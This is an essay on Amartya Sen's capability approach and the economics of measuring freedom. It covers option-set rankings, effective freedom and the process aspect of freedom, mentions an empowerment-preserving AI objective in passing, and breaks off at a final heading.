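# Opportunity and process, agency and well-being: Amartya Sen's distinctions within freedom, and what an option-maximizing assistant does for each

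## What a person achieves and what a person is free to achieve

Amartya Sen is an economist and philosopher who received the 1998 Nobel Prize in Economics for work in social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach collective judgements from its members' differing preferences and interests. In 1979 he introduced the idea of capability, and over the next decade he developed it into the capability approach, a way of judging how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts it with two older approaches. Utilitarians look at how satisfied people are, and resourcists look at how much income or other generally useful means they hold. Sen looks at people's freedom, and much of his work consists of distinguishing between kinds of freedom.

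### Functionings, capability and option sets

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, moving about, living past middle age or taking part in the life of the community. Sen often borrows Adam Smith's example of appearing in public without shame, which takes more expensive clothes in a rich society than in a poor one. Functionings are achievements, meaning that they describe the life a person actually leads.

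Capability is the set of alternative combinations of functionings from which a person can choose. Sen (1987) defines it formally in *Freedom of Choice*, the text of that year's Alfred Marshall Lecture. A list of n entries, one per functioning, describes each possible life, and the capability set contains all the lists open to the person. For example, a poor woman may be able to afford enough food or decent housing, but not both. If the first entry stands for nourishment and the second for shelter, with 1 for having it and 0 for going without, her capability set is {(1,0), (0,1), (0,0)}. A checklist of separate abilities would show nothing wrong, because she can be well nourished and she can be well housed, but it would miss that (1,1) is not in her set. Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, uses this same trade-off to explain why the approach ultimately deals in combinations, even though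 he often speaks of single capabilities for convenience.

An option set consists of the alternatives, of any kind, that are actually available to a person at a given moment. The dishes on a menu form an option set, and so do the goods a shopper can afford. A capability set is an option set whose members are whole ways of living.

The political philosopher Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word "freedom" too far when he applies it to things like health and nourishment, until it seems to cover everything people value. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, replied that he had never called being well nourished a freedom. The freedom is the ability to be well nourished, which a person may or may not use.

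### Why the same bicycle is worth more to one owner than to another

People with the same goods can differ in what they are able to do, which is why Sen considers ways of living even though goods and incomes are much easier to count. In the Marshall Lecture he gives the example of a bicycle, which has the characteristic of being a means of transport. If two people own identical bicycles but one is disabled and cannot ride, they have the same good with the same characteristics, yet the other person can get about far more freely.

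Asking the two owners how they feel does not correct the omission. If the disabled owner has come to terms with the disability and learned to enjoy small things, a survey of contentment will record no loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a disabled owner who finds the bicycle delightful still has no transport.

Personal, social and environmental conditions affect how well a person can turn a good into a functioning. *The capability approach*, a reference entry, calls these conditions conversion factors. They can reverse a comparison between two people. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines two poor people, A and B. A has the higher income and eats more, but also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and ends up more undernourished than B. Someone who allocated help by income or food intake would wrongly put B first.

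Whole countries show a similar pattern. The Marshall Lecture compares South Africa, which had a national product of $2,340 per head in 1984 and a life expectancy of 54, with Sri Lanka, which had $360 per head and a life expectancy of 70. Life expectancy measures an achievement and gives little direct information about freedom, but Sen uses it to represent the freedom to live long because people who can live longer typically choose to. That inference is reasonable for survival but would fail for any option that people often decline.

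### The value of options nobody takes

Economists have long worked with a formal object that looks like a measure of freedom. A consumer's budget set contains every bundle of goods that the consumer can afford: with income m and prices p, it is all the bundles x for which p·x ≤ m. A higher income or lower prices make the set larger. Standard consumer theory, however, puts no value on its size. The value of an option set S is simply the value of its best member:

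V(S) = max u(x), taken over every x in S,

where u(x) is the utility of x to the person choosing. Say that S holds four ways of life, A, B, C and D, worth 10, 7, 4 and 1. The person picks A, and V(S) is 10. Now remove B, C and D. The person still has A, V is still 10, and by this reckoning someone who had four lives to choose from and now has one is exactly as well off as before.

The standard view makes sense if a choice matters only for what it delivers, since losing options that nobody was going to take then matters little. Sen's first objection is to the inference from "the person still gets A" to "the person is still as free". He separates three questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom contributes to the person's well-being, and how much weight it should have in judging social arrangements and actions. A defender of the formula may be right that losing B, C and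 D does the person no harm, but that would answer the second question, not the first.

The formula also assumes that the person's ranking is settled. Someone who might change their mind may want B tomorrow, so unchosen options can matter even to a person who cares only about results. Sen thinks something is lost even when the ranking is settled, though in *The Standard of Living* he says only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss in the living standard of the person left with A. Economists have proposed competing rankings of option sets, which differ on how much an unchosen option should count.

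### Fasting and starving

In his best-known argument that unchosen options count, Sen compares two people who are equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other could eat but declines to on religious grounds. Their functioning is the same with respect to nourishment, but their capabilities are very different, because only the second person has the option of being well fed. Sen's 2005 article uses Gandhi as an example. When he refused food in protest against British rule, he was as badly nourished as a famine victim but had a freedom to eat that the victim lacked.

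This comparison between two people is a weaker objection to the formula V(S) than it first appears. An economist can reply that the person fasting prefers fasting to eating, while the famine victim would much rather eat. The two cases then already differ in utility, so there is no need to count options that nobody took.

The version of the example that counts against the formula involves one person, who prefers fasting to eating and whose food is then taken away. According to the formula, this changes nothing, since going without food was the best option and is still available. But the person can no longer fast, because fasting means going without food that one could have eaten. As the Marshall Lecture puts it, "Self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice." Sen points out that a person may easily prefer fasting to a normal meal and yet not like starving when there is no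 meal to refuse.

Sen offers two ways to build the value of choosing into a theory. The first counts choosing as a functioning in its own right, so a person who loses all the alternatives loses one of the things that make up a life. The second describes functionings more finely, using x/S to mean "choosing x when the whole of S was available". If S shrinks to a smaller set T, the person who had x/S now has x/T, which is different and possibly worse. We can still value a set by its chosen member, because this "refined" description of that member includes the rejected alternatives. Sen regards the difference between the two methods as largely a matter of form.

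Much of the theory of rational choice relies on a consistency condition known as Property α: if a person chooses x from S, and x also belongs to a smaller set T drawn from S, then the person should choose x from T. Sen describes a reader who picks The Times when every newspaper is on sale but might prefer to read no newspaper if the government banned all the others. That breaks Property α if the options are described only by which paper, if any, the person reads. It doesn't if the description also includes the freedom to choose, because The Times chosen freely and The Times as the only permitted paper are then different options. But for the same reason, the condition no longer forbids anything, so an economist who writes freedom into the options gives up a widely used test of whether someone is choosing consistently.

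### Instrumental and intrinsic value

The dispute over option sets rests on a disagreement about why freedom is worth having. Freedom has instrumental value insofar as it helps a person get something else, and intrinsic value insofar as it is worth having for its own sake. The formula V(S) expresses the purely instrumental view. Both views have supporters on the left and the right. Sen places Milton Friedman, who praised "the fecundity of freedom", on the instrumental side with the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who justified individual choice by its effects on the allocation of resources. He places Karl Marx on the intrinsic side with James Buchanan, a champion of individual liberty and democratic rights.

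Sen holds that freedom has both intrinsic and instrumental value, and some of his strongest evidence is for the latter. India had suffered no famine since independence in 1947, which he attributes partly to newspapers and opposition parties that made starvation politically dangerous for governments. China had a controlled press, and its famine of 1958–61 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people, according to the estimates he cites. But the same lecture also shows that India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths in 1981 with Chinese death rates, and that its free press had put little effective pressure on governments to end everyday undernourishment. Anyone who values press freedom only for the lives it saves, and not also for itself, has to adjust how much they value it when figures like these change.

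In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen answers critics, including the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, who would judge how well off people are by what they actually achieve rather than by what they are free to achieve. These critics often argue that a life consists of what happens in it, not what might have happened. Sen's minimal reply is that the capability set includes the combination a person chose, so an evaluator who thinks only achievements count can put all the weight on that combination and ignore the rest. His more substantial reply is that someone who turns down health care with full knowledge of the consequences has a weaker claim on society than someone who never had the chance of it, although both may end up equally ill.

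The reply about information is logically sound, but it assumes that the evaluator knows what is in the set. Evaluators can observe what people achieve, but they mostly have to infer the options people left unused, and they can easily credit people with opportunities that exist only on paper. Sen grants this in a footnote. He says that when we doubt whether a capability is real, as we may when judging equality between women and men, evidence of actual achievement can be more reassuring than a belief that the opportunity exists.

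### Two distinctions within freedom

Sen distinguishes between the opportunity and process aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is what a person is really able to achieve. The process aspect is how the choice comes about, including whether the person decides and whether other people interfere.

The other distinction is between well-being and agency. Well-being freedom is a person's freedom to achieve their own well-being. Agency freedom is the freedom to pursue whatever goals the person has reason to hold, including goals that don't improve their own well-being, such as a cause they are ready to die for.

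Sen's distinction between well-being and agency appeared in print before his distinction between opportunity and process. He set it out in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in April 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen, 1985), which devote one lecture to each side and argue that neither view of a person can be reduced to the other. In his 1987 Marshall Lecture, he presented to economists an argument he had already made in 1985, that having a choice can be valuable in itself. *Inequality Reexamined* (Sen, 1992) returned to well-being and agency and asked whether more freedom can leave a person worse off. According to Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, Sen combined this distinction in a 1993 paper with the one between achieving something and being free to achieve it. The result is four separate questions about the same person: how well the person is doing,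 how far the person's wider goals have been realized, and how free the person is in each respect. Sen treated opportunity and process fully in the Arrow Lectures, which were first published in *Rationality and Freedom* (Sen, 2002). *The Idea of Justice* restated that distinction for a wider readership in 2009.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) name the capability approach as the inspiration for an AI system that would increase people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals, without knowing or guessing which goals they have. In which sense does an assistant that widens options in this way promote freedom?

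## The opportunity aspect of freedom and how it is measured

To claim that a new law or machine has widened the opportunity aspect of a person's freedom, we need a way to compare the person's option sets before and after. The comparison is easy if the person has kept every old option and gained a new one. But most changes add some options and remove others, and then we need a rule for weighing the gains against the losses.

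Economists have proposed many such rules. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) sorts them by how much the evaluator knows about the person's preferences. An evaluator who knows nothing about them can only count the options. If the person has a single settled preference, the evaluator can look for the best option in the set. If the person might come to have any of several preferences, the evaluator can check how well the set would serve each one.

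Each approach gives a different answer in the following example. The four ways to get to work are taking the train, taking the bus, walking and crawling. One traveller has the option set {train, walk}, and another has {train, bus, crawl}. On wet days, both travellers rank the options train, bus, walk, crawl (preference 1). On fine days, they rank them walk, bus, train, crawl (preference 2).

### Counting the options

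Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out to rank option sets by the freedom they offer, apart from any use the person makes of it. They proposed three axioms, or conditions that a ranking should meet:

- Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom. A person who can only take the train has no choice, and neither has a person who can only crawl.
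- A set of two options offers more freedom than either of those options alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove an option that they share, their ranking relative to each other stays the same.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, meaning that if one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third. They proved that the only ranking that meets all these conditions ranks sets by the number of options in them, a principle they called naive.

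The proof works by changing sets one option at a time. The set {train} ties with {walk} because each holds a single option. If we add the bus to both, {train, bus} ties with {walk, bus} by the third axiom. Likewise, {bus} ties with {crawl}, so if we add walking to both, {walk, bus} ties with {walk, crawl}. By transitivity, {train, bus} ties with {walk, crawl}, although the two sets share no options. Swaps of this kind can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so sets of equal size always tie.

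By the second axiom, {train, bus} offers more freedom than {train}. Adding walking to both sets preserves this order, so {train, bus, walk} must offer more than {train, walk}. Repeating this step shows that an extra option always adds freedom, whatever it is and however many options the person already has. A larger set therefore offers more freedom than a smaller one, because dropping options from it until the sizes match reduces its freedom, and what remains ties with the smaller set. In the example, {train, bus, crawl} offers more freedom than {train, bus}, which ties with {train, walk}, so the traveller who can crawl is freer than the one who can walk. Taking the logarithm of the count, as some designers of machine objectives do, leaves this ranking unchanged.

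Foster weakens the axioms to find out which of them produces the result. If a second option never has to increase freedom but can't reduce it, only one more ranking is possible, in which all sets offer the same freedom. The third axiom is more doubtful because it works in both directions. It can reasonably require that adding an option to both sets never reverses their order, but a very good new option might make an earlier difference between them irrelevant, which the axiom rules out. If we relax this axiom too, the possible rankings count options up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. With a ceiling of two, {train, walk} and {train, bus, crawl} tie.

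Even these rankings treat the train and crawling as interchangeable, because they still obey the first axiom. Foster therefore takes the theorem to show what to do with very little information. An evaluator who can't tell the options apart has little to go on except their number. But evaluators are rarely that ignorant, and Foster calls the assumption that nothing can distinguish good options from bad ones "untenable".

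### Looking only at the best option

The formula V(S) = max u(x), from the discussion of budget sets, gives what economists call the set's indirect utility. It assumes that the person has a settled preference. Under preference 1, both travellers take the train, so their sets have equal value. Under preference 2, one walks while the other has to settle for the bus, so {train, walk} is worth more. Crawling doesn't affect either result.

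Indirect utility violates all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. {train} and {crawl} no longer tie, {train, crawl} is no better than {train}, and adding the same option to two sets can remove the difference between them. For example, under preference 1, {bus} is better than {walk}, but {train, bus} is no better than {train, walk}, because the traveller takes the train in both cases. Suppes points out the same failure in *Maximizing freedom of decision* and says that the utility maximizer is "eliminating the concept of freedom".

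The method also assumes that the person knows the options and makes the choice. Extra options then never reduce V(S), because the person can ignore them. Foster considers what would happen if chance or an enemy chose instead. If chance picked, a traveller with {train, bus, crawl} would be better off without crawling as an option. An enemy would always pick the worst option, so adding options could harm the traveller but never help.

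Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu tried to combine the number of options with their quality. One of their rankings compares sets by their best option and breaks ties by the number of options, so {train, bus, crawl} ranks higher under preference 1 and {train, walk} ranks higher under preference 2. Another compares the number of options first and breaks ties by the best option. Their most cautious ranking orders two sets only when number and quality do not conflict, so it leaves these two sets unranked under preference 2.

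Sen proposed a different test in 1991. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if we can match every option in the other set with a separate option in the first that is at least as good. Under preference 1, {train, bus, crawl} passes this test against {train, walk}, because both sets include the train and the bus is better than walking. Under preference 2, neither set passes, because nothing in {train, bus, crawl} is as good as walking, and {train, walk} has too few options to match all three.

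Foster thinks such combinations look ad hoc unless someone can explain why an option has value when the person is certain not to take it. One possible explanation is that the person is not actually certain what they will choose.

### Preferences a person might come to have

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose an option set and later choose one thing from it. They always find a set at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and they may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. This strict preference is impossible if they value sets by V(S), the value of the best member, because the best member of {train, walk} is also the only member of {train} or of {walk}. But it makes sense for a traveller who doesn't know whether tomorrow will be wet or fine, because having both options is a kind of insurance.

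Foster's own approach, effective freedom, builds on this idea. We list the preferences the person might have when the time comes to choose. One set offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference on the list. It offers more if its best option is strictly better under at least one of them. In the example, the two sets tie under preference 1 because both include the train. Under preference 2, walking beats the bus, so {train, walk} offers more effective freedom than {train, bus, crawl}, although it has fewer options.

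We can also describe this result by what each set covers. A set covers an option if, under every preference on the list, it contains something at least as good, so the traveller loses nothing by not having the covered option. {train, walk} covers the bus, because the train is better on wet days and walking is better on fine ones. {train, bus, crawl} doesn't cover walking, because it has nothing as good on a fine day. Foster shows that one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when it covers everything the other covers. When neither set covers everything the other does, we can still count how many options each one covers.

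The outcome of that count depends on which preferences are on the list:

| Preferences on the list | Covered by {train, walk} | Covered by {train, bus, crawl} | Set that offers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 1 only | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Preferences 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | {train, walk} |
| Every possible order of the four options | 2 | 3 | {train, bus, crawl} |

If the list contains only one preference, the method is the same as indirect utility. If it contains every possible order, any option missing from a set is ranked first by some order, so the set covers only its own members and the method becomes Pattanaik and Xu's count. The two older methods are therefore extreme cases of this one. Indirect utility applies when the evaluator knows the person's preference exactly, and the count applies when the evaluator knows nothing about it.

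The difficult step is deciding which preferences to put on the list. If the list includes a preference for crawling over doing anything else, then the option to crawl adds to freedom. Most of us would leave that preference out as unreasonable, but somebody has to make that judgement, and two evaluators with different lists can rank the same sets of options in opposite orders.

### Arrow's formula and the timing of choices

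Effective freedom leaves many pairs of sets unranked. {train} is better than {walk} under preference 1 and worse under preference 2, so neither offers more. Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of social choice theory, argued in 1995 that a concept of freedom needs a complete ranking if it is to have any operational meaning. His solution was to give each preference a probability:

F(S) = p₁ · max u₁(x) + p₂ · max u₂(x) + … + pₘ · max uₘ(x), with each maximum taken over every x in S,

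where uⱼ(x) is the utility of x under preference j and pⱼ is the probability that the person turns out to have that preference. F(S) is the utility of the best option in S under each preference, weighted by how likely the preference is.

Suppose that under each preference the four options have utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. The set {train, walk} contains the best option under both preferences, so its F is 4. The best option in {train, bus, crawl} has utility 4 under preference 1 and 3 under preference 2, so the set's F is 3.5 if the two preferences are equally likely. The set {train, walk} has the higher F unless preference 1 is certain, in which case the two sets tie. Foster shows that, in general, one set offers at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when its F is at least as high for all probabilities of the preferences.

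A complete ranking requires more information, however. With the utilities above and equal probabilities, {train} and {walk} both have an F of 3. If walking on a fine day were worth 10 instead of 4, {walk} would have an F of 6 and rank above {train}, even though the order of the options under each preference would not change. To apply Arrow's formula, we have to decide how a walk on a fine day compares with a dry seat on a wet one, and Foster warns that people may not agree on these utilities or on the probabilities.

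Effective freedom and Arrow's formula both assume that people learn their preference before they have to choose. Suppose instead that the travellers must choose the night before, without a forecast. Being able to either take the train or walk is then less useful, because they can't choose according to the weather. A cautious traveller might judge each option by its worst case. The bus is worth 3 in any weather, while the train and walking can each be worth only 2. For this traveller, {train, bus, crawl} is the better set, because it includes the bus.

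Sen considered this kind of situation in his Arrow Lectures and proposed a stricter test than effective freedom. As Foster explains it, a set passes if it contains a single option that will be at least as good as everything in the other set, whatever the person's preference turns out to be. Neither of our two sets passes against the other.

These approaches all explain why people might value options they end up not taking, but the value is still instrumental because it comes from the chance that they would have taken them. Someone who would fast under every preference on the list gains no effective freedom from having food, so the measure misses what Sen's fasting example was meant to show. *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* notes that people may depart from V(S) either because they are unsure of their future preferences or because they value freedom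 of choice for its own sake. If all we know is that someone prefers {train, walk} to {train}, we can't tell which explanation is right. *Freedom and Social Choice* (Arrow 2006), a later commentary on Sen's work, gives only mild support to the view of freedom as flexibility and points out difficulties in the existing analyses of freedom.

### Whether bad options add freedom

Sen objects that counting ignores how good the options are. In an example that Foster takes from him, one set contains great, terrific and wonderful options, and another contains bad, awful and dismal ones. Each set has three options, so they tie on a count. If every preference on the list puts each of the good options above each of the bad ones, {great} alone offers more effective freedom than all three bad options together. But if people could reasonably disagree about which of the good options is best, {great, terrific}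 and {wonderful} remain unranked.

The objection is really to Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person is able to achieve, and someone whose only option is wonderful can achieve much more than someone whose only option is dismal. The axiom would be hard to fault if freedom were only about having a choice, since neither {wonderful} nor {dismal} offers one.

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without regard to the quality of the options. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter 2021), he separates two kinds of value that freedom can have. The freedom to practise a religion has specific value, which depends on the value of practising a religion. Freedom also has non-specific value, which doesn't depend on what it is the freedom to do. If freedom is valuable in this way, it must make sense to ask how much of it a person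 has. Carter argues that a measure that goes up whenever the options get better measures the value of the options instead. With such a measure, we could describe everything that matters without mentioning an overall amount of freedom. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka accepted that conclusion, but Carter thinks they did so only because they considered no measures except those based on value.

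Carter can still hold that the wonderful options are worth more than the dismal ones. He accepts that both kinds of value matter, and he doesn't object to ranking sets by the quality of their options as long as nobody presents the result as the extent of a person's freedom. He measures that extent by adding up the combinations of actions that other people leave open to a person, taking into account how likely those people are to interfere, which is not quite the same as simply counting options. The combinations matter for the same reason as in the case of the poor woman who could afford food or housing but not both.

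The economist Robert Sugden holds that more opportunity is always better. He agrees that freedom has something like non-specific value, but doubts that anyone can measure its amount without taking a position on what is valuable. Carter concedes that we may need ethical reasons for choosing a particular measure, such as one based on the physical extent of actions. He insists only that the chosen measure should not refer to how valuable the actions are.

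Carter's reply works better for some purposes than others. Someone who believes that everyone has a right to equal freedom has to compare how much freedom different people have, and can't do so by asking how much each of them likes their options. But a government choosing between one good clinic and three terrible ones would make a serious mistake if it looked only at the extent of freedom. Since Sen defines the opportunity aspect by what people can really achieve, a measure of it has to include the quality of their options. Carter's measure is better suited to assessing how much other people leave a person free to do.

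Most people seem to distinguish freedom from quality too. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *Freedom Counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the health insurance plans of two imaginary patients. Each plan gave its patient a choice of one to three hospitals, with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. Participants said which patient had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better, all things considered.

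In one comparison, two patients could each go to only one hospital. One patient's hospital was rated 80% for both staff and comfort, and the other's was rated 60% for both. Most participants (55%) said the patients were equally free, as the first axiom implies, but 42% said the patient with the better hospital had more freedom. In another comparison, one plan offered three mediocre hospitals and the other offered a single excellent one. Most participants (69%) thought the plan with three hospitals gave more freedom, but 73% thought the other plan was better.

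Ferreira and his colleagues also looked for signs that people value freedom for its own sake. They counted it as a sign when a participant preferred the plan with more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's best. More than 80% of participants did this at least once, and it happened in 48% of the comparisons where it was possible. Some of them may have thought of an extra hospital as insurance, because they didn't know the patients' preferences. But that can't easily explain why 36% of participants still judged a plan to be better when it gained a hospital that was clearly worse than the existing ones for both staff and comfort. A weakness of the design is that participants answered the question about freedom before they judged the plans, which may have led them to give freedom more weight.

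### Near-duplicates and diversity

Even if all the options are good, counting them mismeasures freedom when some are nearly the same. Suppose a bus company paints half its buses red and the other half blue. A traveller who can choose between a red bus and a blue bus would count as having as much freedom as one who can choose between a train and a blue bus. If the company used ten colours, its passengers would count as having more freedom than someone who could choose between the train, the bus and walking.

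The problem is that the third axiom doesn't allow an option's contribution to depend on the options already available. By the first axiom, {red bus} ties with {train}, because neither offers a choice. If we add the blue bus to both sets, the third axiom requires that they still tie. But the blue bus gives the train passenger a real alternative and gives the red bus passenger almost nothing new.

An obvious correction is the simplest diversity rule that Ferreira and his colleagues describe, under which a new option adds freedom only if it is unlike everything already in the set. A stricter rule they describe also requires that someone might reasonably prefer the option. Under the stricter rule, {train, walk} and {train, bus, crawl} tie at two options each, because crawling no longer counts.

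These rules need a definition of similarity, and researchers have proposed several competing ones. Similarity doesn't divide options into neat groups. A train at 9:00 is much like one at 9:10, which is much like one at 9:20, and so on, but a train at 9:00 is no substitute for one at 15:00. The number of dissimilar trains depends on how far apart departures must be to count as dissimilar. People can also disagree about which differences matter. Two newspapers with opposing politics are almost identical as physical objects, but a voter who wants to hear both sides would not call them duplicates. Carter's focus on the physical extent of actions helps explain why a second bus adds little freedom, but it makes it harder to explain why a second newspaper may add a lot.

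In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (2004), Carter argues that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms confuse freedom with freedom of choice, and that a person can gain one without gaining the other. On this view, the traveller who gains a blue bus could have more freedom, since there is one more thing that nobody prevents them from doing, but hardly any more freedom of choice.

Effective freedom deals with duplicates without a separate definition of similarity. If nobody on the list of possible preferences cares about the colour of a bus, {red bus, blue bus} offers the same freedom as {red bus}. But if the list includes every possible ranking of the options, some will rank the blue bus first, so it counts as a full extra option.

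Participants in the hospital study treated a near-duplicate almost the same as a distinct option. One plan had two hospitals, the first rated 69% for staff and 91% for comfort, the second 71% and 89%. When a larger plan added a third hospital rated 70% and 90%, 73% of participants said that the larger plan gave more freedom. The figure was 75% when the added hospital was clearly different from the others, and 55% when it was very bad. This is evidence that people count options when they judge freedom, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore duplication. A hospital with almost the same ratings still has its own location and waiting list, so participants may have thought it offered more than a bus in another colour would.

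## The process aspect of freedom and how it is violated

Counting options, looking for the best one and allowing for several possible preferences are all ways of comparing option sets, and none of them depends on who made the choice or why an option was missing. In his 2005 article on human rights, Sen uses the case of a woman called Natasha to show why both matter.

Natasha has thought it over and decided to go out for the evening, which is safe and, in her judgement, the ideal thing to do. In one version of the story, some authoritarian guardians of society consider it unseemly for her to go out, so they make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes. In another version, they order her to go out for the evening, and she does exactly what she had planned.

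Both versions violate the process aspect of her freedom, because someone else decides what she does and forces her to do it. Being forced to polish shoes also obviously violates the opportunity aspect, since she would never choose it given a reasonable alternative. Sen separates the two aspects by comparing the cases in pairs. Going out freely and going out under orders lead to the same evening, so they differ mainly in process. The two forced cases involve the same kind of process, so they differ mainly in opportunity.

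The word "mainly" matters because Sen accepts that the order to go out may also reduce Natasha's opportunities, since her option set has shrunk from {go out, stay in} to {go out}. Any measure that gives weight to options people don't take will show a loss. We might then wonder whether a good enough measure of opportunity would already cover process, making separate treatment unnecessary.

### Deciding for oneself and immunity from interference

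Natasha's guardians violate both parts of the process aspect, as Sen describes it in *Rationality and Freedom*, by deciding for her and by interfering. But someone can violate one part without the other. A thief who steals a commuter's bicycle has interfered, but the commuter still decides how to get to work. In another case, a colleague may have already explained a committee member's concerns to the meeting better than she would have. Nobody has stopped her from speaking, but she may still have wanted to speak for herself. Sen treats that as a reasonable thing to want, even when it doesn't improve the result. He also notes that someone can gain "more direct control over the levers of operation" and yet become less able to bring about what they value.

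Immunity from interference is close to what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative freedom, the absence of restraints that other people or the state impose. Positive freedom is what a person can actually do, taking everything into account. In the Marshall Lecture, Sen describes someone who goes hungry because wages are low or there is no work, although nobody has prevented them from looking for a better job. This person lacks positive freedom even though their negative freedom is intact. He argues that even a terrible famine can happen without violating anyone's negative freedom. Many famines have happened while food was fairly plentiful, because groups such as landless labourers could no longer afford it.

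Sen still thinks interference matters in itself. He calls one person's deliberate violation of another's freedom "especially obnoxious", and thinks it can deserve particular attention even when the victim's overall positive freedom stays much the same. But he disagrees with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treats rights against interference as constraints on what each of us may do. Suppose a neighbour could get Natasha released by making one phone call. On Nozick's view, the neighbour respects her rights even without calling, because not calling doesn't interfere with her. Sen sees a tension in valuing non-interference so highly while requiring nobody to defend it. He would count the violation itself as a bad consequence, which gives the neighbour a reason to call.

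Sen argues that freedoms of this kind matter to the very poor, which some people doubt. His evidence is that Indian voters defeated Indira Gandhi's government in the election it called to legitimize its emergency rule. The result shows that poor voters did not simply accept the emergency. It is weaker evidence that they valued political liberty for its own sake, because they may have been punishing the government for how it had used its powers.

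### Three ways to interfere with a choice

In Natasha's case, the force is out in the open. Foster describes less obvious violations using the example of Jill, a new graduate who becomes a teacher. He gives three versions of how this might have come about:

- Before Jill chose, her society had removed most other occupations, including her favourite, civil engineering, because it considered them inappropriate for women. Foster calls this agenda manipulation.
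- Jill comes from a small village, where people put heavy pressure on her to follow the preferences of a local chieftain. This is preference manipulation.
- A government official made the choice on her behalf. This is choice manipulation.

Each kind of manipulation is likely to change which job Jill gets. But Foster thinks we might judge the outcome differently even if she got the job she would have chosen freely, because she had little autonomy and depended on luck and other people's whims.

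The point about luck suggests that part of the harm is a loss of opportunity after all. Suppose Jill prefers teaching. If engineering is closed to women, she loses nothing today, but she would have lost a great deal if she had preferred engineering. Effective freedom compares option sets under every preference a person might have, so it already reflects that loss. It also reflects the loss when an official decides, as long as we treat the job the official picks as the only one open to her.

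It does not register the village's pressure, because every job is still open to Jill and her option set is unchanged. The pressure can even make other restrictions look harmless. If an evaluator lists only the preferences Jill is now likely to have, the list may no longer include a preference for engineering, and closing the profession to her would then not reduce her effective freedom.

Preference manipulation is also the hardest of the three to define. Parents, friends and teachers influence what everyone wants, and few of us would call all of that manipulation. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the influence leaves a person able to question it. Sen values the freedom to examine and revise one's preferences, whether or not one uses it. By this standard, a village that punishes Jill for having doubts violates her freedom, but an enthusiastic teacher who makes her want to teach does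 not. Many cases fall between the two, such as that of a girl who has never met a female engineer.

### Unequal care for equal lifespans

Sen says that the idea of capability "cannot possibly deal adequately" with the process aspect of freedom. His 2005 article illustrates this with an example about medical care. Given the same care, women tend to live longer than men. Someone who cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long could therefore argue for giving women less care than men for the same health problems. Sen thinks that fairness in the process can reasonably override equality of capability here.

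Under the policy, a woman with pneumonia would get worse treatment than a man with pneumonia because she is a woman. That seems especially wrong, and it would be unfair even if men and women lived equally long. A defender of capability might reply that the policy is wrong simply because it shortens women's lives. That objection misses this unfairness, and it also applies to anything that helps one group at another's expense, including many policies that most supporters of equality accept.

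The example shows that equality of capability can't be the only principle of justice. But it uses a wider notion of process than Natasha's case does. The women might make every decision about the care they are offered, without obstruction, and still be treated unequally. Another of Sen's examples also uses this wider notion. A prisoner sentenced without a proper trial has suffered a violation of human rights no matter what a fair trial would have decided. The prisoner's complaint is about the procedure, and having more choices would not resolve it.

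Sen uses the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to show how much of justice the idea of capability covers. Rawls gives priority to basic liberties, requires that positions and offices be open to everyone, and then adds the Difference Principle, which concerns how advantages are distributed. He measures those advantages by people's holdings of "primary goods", such as income and wealth. Sen would measure them by capabilities instead, but he would keep Rawls's concerns with liberty and open offices, because information about capabilities is not enough to deal with either.

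### Making the process part of the outcome

Sen's own notation seems to weaken this argument. As in the fasting case, he can write x/S for "choosing x when the whole of S was available". If S is {go out, stay in}, Natasha's evening is (go out)/S when she chooses it freely and (go out)/{go out} when her guardians order her to leave. These are two different outcomes, and we can rank the first above the second without mentioning process separately. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen distinguishes a culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that result came about.

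If capability sets contained outcomes described in this way, they might capture process after all. To test this, suppose that S is {teaching, engineering, nursing} and T is {teaching, nursing}, and that Jill ends up teaching in every case.

| How Jill becomes a teacher | Description of the result |
|---|---|
| She chooses freely from all three jobs | teaching/S |
| Her society bars women from engineering | teaching/T |
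| Nobody happens to be hiring engineers | teaching/T |
| Her village pressures her into wanting to teach | teaching/S |
| An official assigns her to teaching | teaching/{teaching} |

The notation x/S distinguishes a free choice from the official's decision because it includes what else was available. But it doesn't include who limited the options or how Jill came to want what she wants. A ban on women engineers therefore gets the same description as a slump in construction, although only the ban involves interference, and the village's pressure gets the same description as a free choice.

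We could add this information to a comprehensive outcome, which need not be limited to the available options. But then we would be describing what other people did, as well as what Jill was able to do or be. In the medical example, a woman's treatment and the alternatives open to her might look adequate on their own, and we would see the unfairness only by comparing them with a man's treatment. Sen's claim about capability therefore holds, with a qualification. An evaluator can include process in outcomes, but an individual's capability set can include only part of it.

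### What happens to the consistency test

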